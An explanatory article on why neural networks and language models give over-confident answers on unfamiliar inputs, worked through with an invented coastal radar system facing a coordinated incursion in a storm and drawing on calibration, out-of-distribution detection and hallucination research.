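# Why AI models are over-confident in unfamiliar conditions, such as a coordinated incursion during extreme weather, and how this is tested and detected

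## What does it mean for a model to be over-confident on an unfamiliar input?

A machine-learning model learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many models attach a probability to each answer, which engineers call the model's confidence. A model is over-confident when its confidence is higher than the proportion of its answers that are right. This can happen on ordinary inputs, but it is more serious when an input is unlike anything in the training examples, because the answer may well be wrong while the confidence may still be high.

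Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described such a case in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", although it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

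That last remark could mean that the program's average confidence was about 90%, some 65 points above its accuracy. It could also mean that the program was highly confident on 90% of the cases. If so, at least 65% of all its answers were both confident and wrong, even if it was confident in every correct answer.

This is an official's spoken account, not a published study. Defense One's report doesn't include the number of images, the accuracy on the first feed or how the program computed its confidence. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the account which change caused the failure. In 2026, Air Force Times reported the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which is more than Simpson claimed. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One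 cites, similarly blames the data. She calls an algorithm brittle if it fails outside a narrow set of assumptions, and she attributes brittleness to data with too much of one vantage point and too little of the others.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs it learned from and how often each kind appeared. If the training set for a harbour camera's model has three pictures of hovercraft and a million of other vessels, the model has effectively not learned to recognise hovercraft. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that never or almost never appeared in training.

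Researchers usually distinguish two ways in which inputs depart from the training distribution. In covariate shift, known kinds of object appear under changed conditions, such as a familiar boat in fog. The distribution of inputs *x*, written p(*x*), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct label *y*, written p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, and of rain or fog heavier than the designers had anticipated. In semantic shift, the input shows a kind of object or behaviour that was absent from training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of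 an airplane, for which neither of its two possible answers is correct.

This distinction affects how the model should respond. The operator still wants the boat in fog to be classified as "boat", but for the airplane the model should make no prediction at all, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Some detection research, such as *COOkeD* (2025), counts inputs with covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. By that standard, a detector can leave the fogged boat unflagged and still succeed, even if the classifier then gets the boat wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) sets a wider standard, under which a system needs one detector to flag a bicycle if bicycles are new to it, and another to flag nightfall, when every object may be familiar but performance could drop.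 The wider standard suits surveillance in bad weather, since an operator needs a warning in both situations.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs do not. For a model trained on cars and trucks, a bus would be near-OOD and a dog far-OOD. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect because they have so much in common with the known classes. It also applies "near" and "far" to covariate shift, according to how much the image statistics change. *COOkeD* reserves "far" for new classes that also come with a marked change in appearance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) measures both kinds of shift in graded levels, which makes near and far a matter of degree. Two papers that report far-OOD results may therefore have tested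 different things.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is no more settled. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings of it and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. Simpson's test is hard to classify because the objects were still missiles, which suggests covariate shift, but Hodge and colleagues list a changed camera angle among the causes of semantic shift.

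### Unfamiliar to which model?

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the model's training data and its task. Freezing weather is familiar to a coastguard officer but can be unfamiliar to a model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a review of testing for the US Air Force, points out that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in it. The task matters just as much, because it determines what the model has to recognise. "Snow" and "beach" are labels in ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that other datasets might treat them as background. Snow can therefore be something one model is meant to recognise and a change of conditions for another.

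There is also the system around the model to consider. Regulators or operators approve a system for stated operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car for the European market:

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the car's operating conditions altogether.
- A rare European sign lies inside them, but the training images may hold too few examples for the model to learn it.
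- Another European sign may be present in the training images and still go unlearned, because of the way the developers configured the training.

Hodge and colleagues count both European signs as out-of-distribution for the model, although the system's approved operating conditions cover them. So a system can receive unfamiliar inputs even when its operator keeps it within those conditions.

An edge case is a rare but possible situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers built the system for. Edge cases and OOD inputs overlap but are not the same. If the developers recorded or simulated many hurricanes, a hurricane is still an edge case for the system but is no longer unfamiliar to the model. An ordinary input can also be OOD because nobody thought to collect examples of it.

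### From raw scores to a confidence figure

A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, first computes a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(class *k*) = e^(logit *k*) / sum of e^(logit) over all classes

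For example, a model might assign logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the classes boat, bird and buoy. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their total is about 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives about 67% for boat, 24% for bird and 9% for buoy. The model's answer is "boat" and its confidence is 67%.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 67%, 24% and 9%, even though every raw score is now far lower. Softmax compares only the listed classes and assigns no probability to "none of these". When the cat-dog model receives the airplane, its two probabilities must still add up to 100%, and nearly all of it can go to one class if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates dogs from cats in the training data. Li and colleagues argue that a high probability of this kind reflects which known label fits best. The input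 may still belong under none of them.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 90% confidence, about 90% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common way to put a number on the mismatch. The tester sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Here are 100 invented predictions:

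| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 43 | 86% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 10 = 8 percentage points. In the top bin, 7 of the 50 answers are wrong, compared with the roughly 2 expected at an average confidence of 96%.

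ECE uses the size of each gap but ignores its direction, so an under-confident model can score as badly as an over-confident one. The score also depends on the inputs used to measure it. If Simpson meant an average confidence of 90%, his program's gap on the unfamiliar feed was about 65 points, but the program could still be well calibrated on the feed where it performed well. A finding of good calibration is therefore of little use until one knows which inputs the testers used.

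### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. The first is noise in the data, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. A faint radar echo at extreme range may fit a small boat and a large wave equally well, and more training examples would not help the model separate them. The second is a gap in the training data, which causes epistemic uncertainty. If the model was never trained on a certain type of craft, for example, adding examples of it would reduce the uncertainty.

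An example with two models shows the difference between noise and missing knowledge. Suppose both learned to separate boats from waves, and both give one echo a 50% chance of being a boat. For a second echo, one model gives "boat" 100% and the other gives "wave" 100%. The average prediction is 50/50 for both echoes. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is zero for a certain answer and one bit for an even two-way split, so both averaged predictions have an entropy of one bit. Li and colleagues set out the usual decomposition, in which this total equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a remainder that reflects their disagreement. For the first echo, each model's own entropy is one bit and the remainder is zero, so the uncertainty is all noise. For the second, each model's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit comes from missing knowledge.

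Suppose the operator has only one of those two models. Its confidence is 100% on the echo where the two disagreed, and the operator cannot tell from that figure that the model is missing knowledge. Over-confidence on an unfamiliar input often takes this form.

### A coastal surveillance system

In an invented example, a system watches a stretch of coast with radar and cameras. Software joins successive detections of the same moving object into a track, and a model sorts each track into one of four classes: bird, weather clutter (false echoes from rain and waves), civil craft or intruder. The model's training set has 100,000 tracks, of which 1,000 (1%) are intruders. The developers recorded most of the tracks in moderate weather, and every intruder in the set came alone.

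Because intruders are so rare, ordinary scores are misleading. A model that classified every harmless track correctly but never labelled anything an intruder would be 99% accurate on data like these. If a model gave every track a 1% chance of being an intruder, it would be perfectly calibrated for that class, but it couldn't distinguish intruders from harmless tracks.

When its confidence reaches 90%, the system acts automatically. It clears birds and clutter from the display, logs civil craft, and raises an alarm for intruders. Tracks below 90% go to a human operator, who may catch a mistake. Mistakes made at 90% or above skip that check, and two kinds are dangerous.

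One form of over-confidence is a confident all-clear, in which the model dismisses a real intruder as harmless. Suppose a low boat approaches among breaking waves, and its radar echo appears and vanishes much as clutter does. The model produces logits of 1 for bird, 6 for clutter, 2 for civil craft and 1 for intruder. Softmax turns these into 97% for clutter and less than 1% for intruder. The system then drops the track from the display, so nobody looks at it.

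An over-confident model can also raise a false alarm. For example, a dozen fishing boats might head for the same harbour ahead of a storm, moving fast and close together, and the model might label them intruders with 95% confidence. A patrol vessel would then go out in dangerous seas to intercept fishermen, and would be unavailable elsewhere along the coast.

A coordinated incursion in a storm would combine both kinds of shift. The storm changes how familiar boats look, which is covariate shift. It also produces heavier clutter than the training tracks contain, and clutter is one of the model's own classes. A group of craft acting together is a semantic shift, because that behaviour is absent from training. Unlike the airplane, however, these craft have a correct label on the model's list, "intruder", so the model could still classify them correctly despite having no examples of intruders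 that behave this way. No published test appears to have evaluated a surveillance model on exactly this combination, so any estimate of how often it would be right has to draw on separate evidence about weather, unfamiliar objects and coordinated behaviour.

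## Why does a neural network give high confidence to inputs unlike its training data?

Softmax forces a classifier to choose among its known classes, even when none of them fits. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so it answers just as fluently. The forced choice alone doesn't explain the high confidence, because the coastal system's model could give each of its four classes 25%. High confidence requires one logit to be well above the others, and ordinary training pushes logits apart.

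### Training widens the gaps between logits

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one training example, the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is zero only when *p* is 100%, which softmax can approach but never reach. The table below shows the effect of multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0, from the earlier example of a boat, a bird and a buoy, by the same number. The correct class is "boat".

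| Multiplier | Logits | Confidence in "boat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they measured an expected calibration error of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for a five-layer network of a 1998 design. While they trained another 110-layer network, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% even as its loss on those images got worse, so a developer who watched only the accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

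Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in networks that were deeper or wider, or that had a weaker penalty on large weights, though they do not claim to have shown causation. Their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the study explains why confidence is high in general. An unfamiliar input will also receive high confidence if something in it produces the same large logits.

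### A few matching features can be enough

A network can tell known classes apart well using only the features that distinguish them, so the rest of the input may have little effect on the logits, even parts that would look odd to a person. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed an extreme case of this using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. A network trained on handwritten digits soon assigned digit labels with 99.99% confidence to images that look nothing like digits.

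They then tested AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its median confidence across the classes was 88% for patterned images and 22% for images resembling television static, although the static images still reached 99% or more in 45 classes. The image that AlexNet labelled a starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but did not show a starfish. Many of the patterns repeated one element, and when the researchers removed the extra copies, confidence often dropped slightly. They argue that the extra copies should have lowered confidence if the network had learned the overall structure of objects.

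Newer networks have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet, on ResNet-50 (a later convolutional network) and on ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. It also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 97% for AlexNet, 98% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for the transformer, with less than 4% of the pixels altered. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool. Retraining with fooling images as an extra class gave uneven protection. ResNet-50's median confidence on evolved static fell from 80% to 3%, but the pixel-by-pixel search, with three times as many tries, still reached 99.7%.

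All these images came from a deliberate search. They prove that confident mistakes exist, but not that inputs causing them will often occur by chance. Intruders may well plan their approach to defeat a classifier, whereas a storm could cause such mistakes only by chance.

The same mechanism could work without any search, as with the low boat that the coastal model took for clutter. If the model had learned to separate clutter from boats mainly by how often the echo vanishes, it would give little weight to anything else. It might then classify the boat as clutter even if the boat was holding a steady course for the shore alongside eleven others, which no clutter in the training set did.

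### Far from the data, confidence can approach 100%

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result about networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input unchanged if the input is positive, and zero otherwise.

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many regions.
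2. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The points α*x* lie on a ray that leads away from the origin and eventually away from the data. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it, so a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and remain there.
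3. In that last region, the logit of class *k* is α*s*ₖ + *c*ₖ, where the slope *s*ₖ is the rate at which the logit changes along the ray and *c*ₖ is a constant. The gap between classes *k* and *j* is α(*s*ₖ − *s*ⱼ) + (*c*ₖ − *c*ⱼ). If class *k* has the largest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit.
4. The softmax confidence in class *k* equals 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes). Each term in that sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence tends to 100%.

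If the slopes are 2, 1 and 0 and the constants are zero, the logits are those in the table above, with α as the multiplier. Moving five times as far along the ray raises the confidence from 67% to over 99%, although the input contains no new evidence of a boat.

The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear all the way to the logits, which holds for ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this. The result holds for almost every direction, with exceptions because two classes can tie for the largest slope. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It doesn't give a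 typical distance at which confidence becomes high, and the winning class may be unrelated to what the input shows.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random pixels by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. But when the researchers forced the values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. So the effect can also appear in images within the permitted range, although these images were rather artificial.

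Some inputs, such as time, have no fixed upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that take time as an input, and reports that predictions can reach their limiting distribution only a few years beyond the time points supplied to the model. A radar model's inputs may be more like time than like the pixel values of a photograph, because echo strength or the number of other tracks nearby can go well beyond anything in the training set unless the software caps it.

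Many current networks use smoother units than ReLU, and GELU is one of the most common. Rocha and colleagues trained small GELU networks to reproduce *x*² between −3 and 3, then examined their outputs far outside that range. In 14 of 15 networks, the output kept growing in both directions. With sigmoid units, an older type whose output is bounded, it levelled off. These networks had a single input and estimated a number, so the experiment supports the claim that raw outputs keep growing but does not test confidence.

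Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common correction for over-confidence, cannot prevent the effect because the gaps between them still grow without limit. Some training methods increase how far an input must be from the training data before the network becomes highly confident. The effect also depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, gives nearly equal probabilities far from the data, where every bump is close to zero.

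### Many predictions drift towards an average instead

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a pattern that seems to contradict the theorem. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them under covariate shift. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs or blur added to faces. Others came from real differences between collections:

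- sketches and artistic renditions in place of photographs
- clip art of furniture in place of product pictures
- new subtypes of known animals and objects (two datasets)
- skin lesions of patients from a different country
- product reviews by different Amazon customers

Kang and colleagues measured how much each test set differed from the training data by training a simple second model to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant it could not separate them, and a score of 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the main network's predictions moved closer to one constant answer. This was usually close to the "optimal constant solution", the best answer the network could have given without seeing the input. The pattern held for image and text networks and for three loss functions.

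Under cross-entropy, the optimal constant solution (the best single prediction to give for every input) is the frequency of each label in the training data. Suppose 99 of every 100 training examples are harmless and the model must assign all of them the same probability *q* of being harmless. Its average loss is −0.99 ln(*q*) − 0.01 ln(1 − *q*). The loss is 0.69 for *q* = 50%, 0.056 for 99% and 0.070 for 99.9%, and its minimum is at exactly 99%.

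Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming signals by weights and usually adds fixed numbers, called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the few combinations of features that the training inputs contain. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of these combinations, so the signals they produce shrink in the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which alone produce an output close to the label frequencies. The researchers measured the shrinkage on rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 images and sketches of ImageNet classes, and derived a similar effect mathematically for a simplified type of ReLU network.

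They also found exceptions. When they altered digits to mislead a classifier, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to faces whose age a network had to estimate. The network gave higher ages, possibly because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar disturbance can therefore strengthen a prediction if it resembles a useful feature. Heavy rain on a radar screen could do this if its echoes resemble a known class.

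*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the average confidence of networks on images that belong to none of their classes. The figures below are for networks without special training against over-confidence.

| Training images | Confidence on familiar test images | Confidence on another dataset | Confidence on random pixels |
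|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 84% (house numbers) | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 83% | 48% (house numbers) | 75% |
| House numbers | 98% | 75% (CIFAR-10) | 75% |
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 59% (clothing) | 27% |
| Clothing | 97% | 78% (handwritten digits) | 86% |

Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images in every row, the same direction that Kang and colleagues found, but it seldom fell far enough. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a network that had fully reverted to the label frequencies would have a confidence of 10%, not 84% or 87%. On a further set of noise images, the CIFAR-100 network averaged 92%, which is higher than its confidence on familiar photographs. These averages also don't show how much confidence varied between images, and a system would act on the images with the highest confidence.

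### How both results can hold

The theorem and the drift are compatible because the gap between two logits has one part that grows with distance, α(*s*ₖ − *s*ⱼ), and a constant part, *c*ₖ − *c*ⱼ. For two classes with a slope difference of 0.01 and a constant part of 0.5, the gap at α = 10 is 0.6 and the confidence is 65%, close to the 62% that the constant part gives alone. At α = 1,000 the gap is 10.5 and the confidence is above 99.99%. If an unfamiliar input produces weak signals, the network can therefore stay near its constant answer over a long distance and still become almost certain in the end. This example is simplified, because the slopes and constants change whenever the input crosses into another region.

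The two groups also studied different questions. Hein and colleagues proved what happens to almost any single input as it grows without limit. Kang and colleagues averaged over whole test sets, mostly of real images at realistic distances, and they say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

Rocha and colleagues offer a different reconciliation, based on three points. Softmax outputs cannot diverge, normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside a network) keep those signals bounded, and the output for distant inputs in high dimensions depends on little more than the network's biases. The first point does not resolve the question for classifiers, since a probability that cannot exceed 100% can still settle at 100%. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks without it. The third point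 is essentially the account Kang and colleagues give, and it has the best support.

In the coastal system, a moderately unusual storm may therefore make the model's output drift towards the average. An extreme sensor reading, or a disturbance that resembles a known class, may instead make the model assign near-certain confidence to an arbitrary class. Neither study tested a surveillance model, so the evidence cannot show which outcome would be more common.

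### When the average is itself an all-clear

A drift towards the average produces cautious predictions when the classes are balanced, but 99% of the tracks in the coastal system's training set are harmless. If a model trained to separate "harmless" from "intruder" reverts to these label frequencies, it will answer "harmless" with 99% confidence. The system would treat this as a confident all-clear, although the figure reflects nothing about the track itself. This is an inference from the work of Kang and colleagues, who did not report a test with classes this unequal.

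With four classes, whether the operator sees the track depends on how the software uses the probabilities. Suppose the harmless tracks consist of 50,000 clutter, 30,000 birds and 19,000 civil craft. The constant answer is then 50% clutter, 30% bird, 19% civil craft and 1% intruder. No single class reaches the 90% threshold, so the track goes to the operator, as it should. If the software adds up the three harmless classes before applying the threshold, the total is 99% and the track disappears from the display. The track would also disappear without this addition if clutter alone made up more than 90% of the training tracks. Training on equal numbers of harmless and intruder tracks would shift the constant answer to about 50% harmless and 50% intruder.

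Kang and colleagues assume that the labels occur about as often in the shifted data as in training, but a coordinated incursion breaks that assumption. If 12 of 40 unfamiliar tracks are intruders and the model gives each track a 1% chance of being one, the expected number of intruders is only 0.4. The model's 99% confidence that a track is harmless was right on average for the training set, but it is far too high here, where only 70% of the tracks are harmless. Rocha and colleagues consider a drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects than a runaway output, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion. A 99% all-clear would look normal to an operator who sees thousands of them a day.

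The constant answer also depends on what the developers train the network to predict. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each option: 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best constant choice. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

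The same rewards would not protect the coastal system. Labelling every track "harmless" earns an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−4) = 0.95, while always abstaining earns zero, so a network that reverted to its average would still label the track harmless. Always abstaining becomes the better choice only when the penalty for missing an intruder is more than 99 times the reward for a correct all-clear.

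## Do language models know when a situation is unfamiliar?

The coastal system's classifier can only choose among four labels. Suppose the operator adds a language model that takes in radar summaries, weather bulletins and patrol reports and writes advice for the duty officer. A language model also ends in a softmax, but it spreads the probability over tokens, the words and pieces of words that it writes one at a time. It can therefore write "I don't know" or ask for another radar sweep. But its advice can read just as smoothly when its training data contained nothing like the current situation.

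### What is still outside the training data

The developers of the coastal classifier can search their 100,000 tracks for a given type of boat. Searching the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web is much harder, because companies seldom publish the text and it may describe one event in many different words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be an unlikely question in the training data. But it is a well-known riddle, so it could equally be common there.

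*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses military planning exercises based on real conflicts, which models may have seen in training. The researchers gave models the opening of each exercise and discarded the exercise if a model's continuation matched the historical record too closely. A more exact statistical check needed the models' logits, so they could run it only on models with openly available weights.

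Some inputs are still clearly unfamiliar. Training text stops at a cutoff date, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that a model predicts plausible continuations instead of retrieving verified facts. A search tool can help with last week's news, but not with a boat that appeared on the radar ten minutes ago. The coastguard's logs are private, so they are probably absent from the training text too. Familiar facts can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Training text may cover storms, smuggling and fishing fleets at length without describing twelve boats that use a storm to hide among a fishing fleet.

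Researchers can also guarantee that a question is unfamiliar by inventing its subject. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names and allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. In 34% of responses, the model instead assigned a phenotype to the nonexistent species. This error rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model, and was 2.5% for the larger GPT-5. A model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score, so the test needs a matching set of real species to show whether a model can tell known species from unknown ones.

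### Three kinds of confidence

A classifier reports one confidence figure, but there are at least three ways to get one from a language model, and they can disagree.

**Token probabilities** come directly from the softmax. The tester multiplies them to get the probability of a whole answer, so three tokens at 90%, 80% and 50% give 36%. This measures confidence in a particular wording. If a model splits 90% evenly among three phrasings of the same warning, each gets only 30%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. However, *"My answer is C"*, a study cited by *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), found that first-token probabilities do not match the answers that instruction-tuned models write out.

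**A stated percentage** is the figure a model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match the token probabilities. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such statements measured uncertainty poorly or did not carry over to new tasks, and another in which further training improved them.

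A tester can measure **agreement across repeated answers** by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often the answers have the same meaning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, and comparing them would have given a user reason to doubt them. But a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered 2 or 3 each time, so at least five of the ten answers agreed on the same wrong number.

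Testers can check the calibration of all three kinds of confidence the same way they check a classifier's, so a report that calls a language model "well calibrated" should specify which kind was tested.

### How post-training changes calibration

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4, a 2023 model. On multiple-choice questions, its token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

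The difference comes from what each training stage rewards. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, as in the earlier example of harmless tracks. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied used the same loss and still became over-confident, probably because their developers trained them repeatedly on the same pictures until they classified almost all of the pictures correctly. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text far fewer times.

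Suppose that reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The model has learned that answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If it always answers A, it scores 0.60 on average. Training therefore pushes the probability that the model answers A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Real post-training uses more varied rewards and often limits how far the model can move from its starting point, so the effect is usually weaker.

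Good calibration on exam questions may not extend to unfamiliar situations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier evidence that miscalibration is especially severe on rare and out-of-distribution inputs.

### The argument that training rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that confident errors are a predictable result of how developers train and score language models. They make a separate argument for each stage of training.

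The pretraining part concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can give a stranger's birthday correctly only if the training text contained it. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthday appears just once. A statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much of the wider distribution the sample missed. About 20% of the birthdays in similar text would therefore be new to the model. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state birthdays for those people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

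The formal version holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of one-off facts, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If *s* = 20%, *E* = 364 and δ = 0, a model trained on 100 million examples must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%.

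A model can escape this limit if δ is large, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider such errors unavoidable only for models that imitate their training text well. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but they argue that it often fails to do so because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of scoring. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, human preferences can have a similar effect because raters often prefer confident answers.

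Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With the coastal system's threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering. At 80%, it loses 1 point on average, so it does better to abstain.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a transformer must always generate a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so incentives can change only the style of its output. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and it is the one the duty officer needs. The wide range of results on invented species shows that some models give this answer far more reliably than others.

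A more serious objection is that the argument doesn't separate two possible causes of wrong answers. The model may have nothing inside it that distinguishes known from unknown facts, or training may have rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, described the 2025 paper as "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), comes with an experiment on four models and 4,326 factual questions, but the experiment varies only the instructions given to trained models, not their training. The distinction matters in practice because a model that can't tell known from unknown facts would still lack that ability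 after better scoring fixed the incentive.

The theory also barely covers new situations, because it assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when that assumption fails. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework has no notion of truth separate from the source documents, so any statement absent from them counts as a hallucination, even a correct report of a new incursion.

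### Do models decline questions they cannot answer?

*AbstentionBench* measured how often models decline to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues collected unanswerable questions from existing datasets and made more by deleting the background from maths and science problems. The benchmark has over 35,000 of these questions across 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer, others concern events after the model's training, and many omit a necessary detail. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. A surveillance report that gives a boat's position but not its heading has the same kind of gap.

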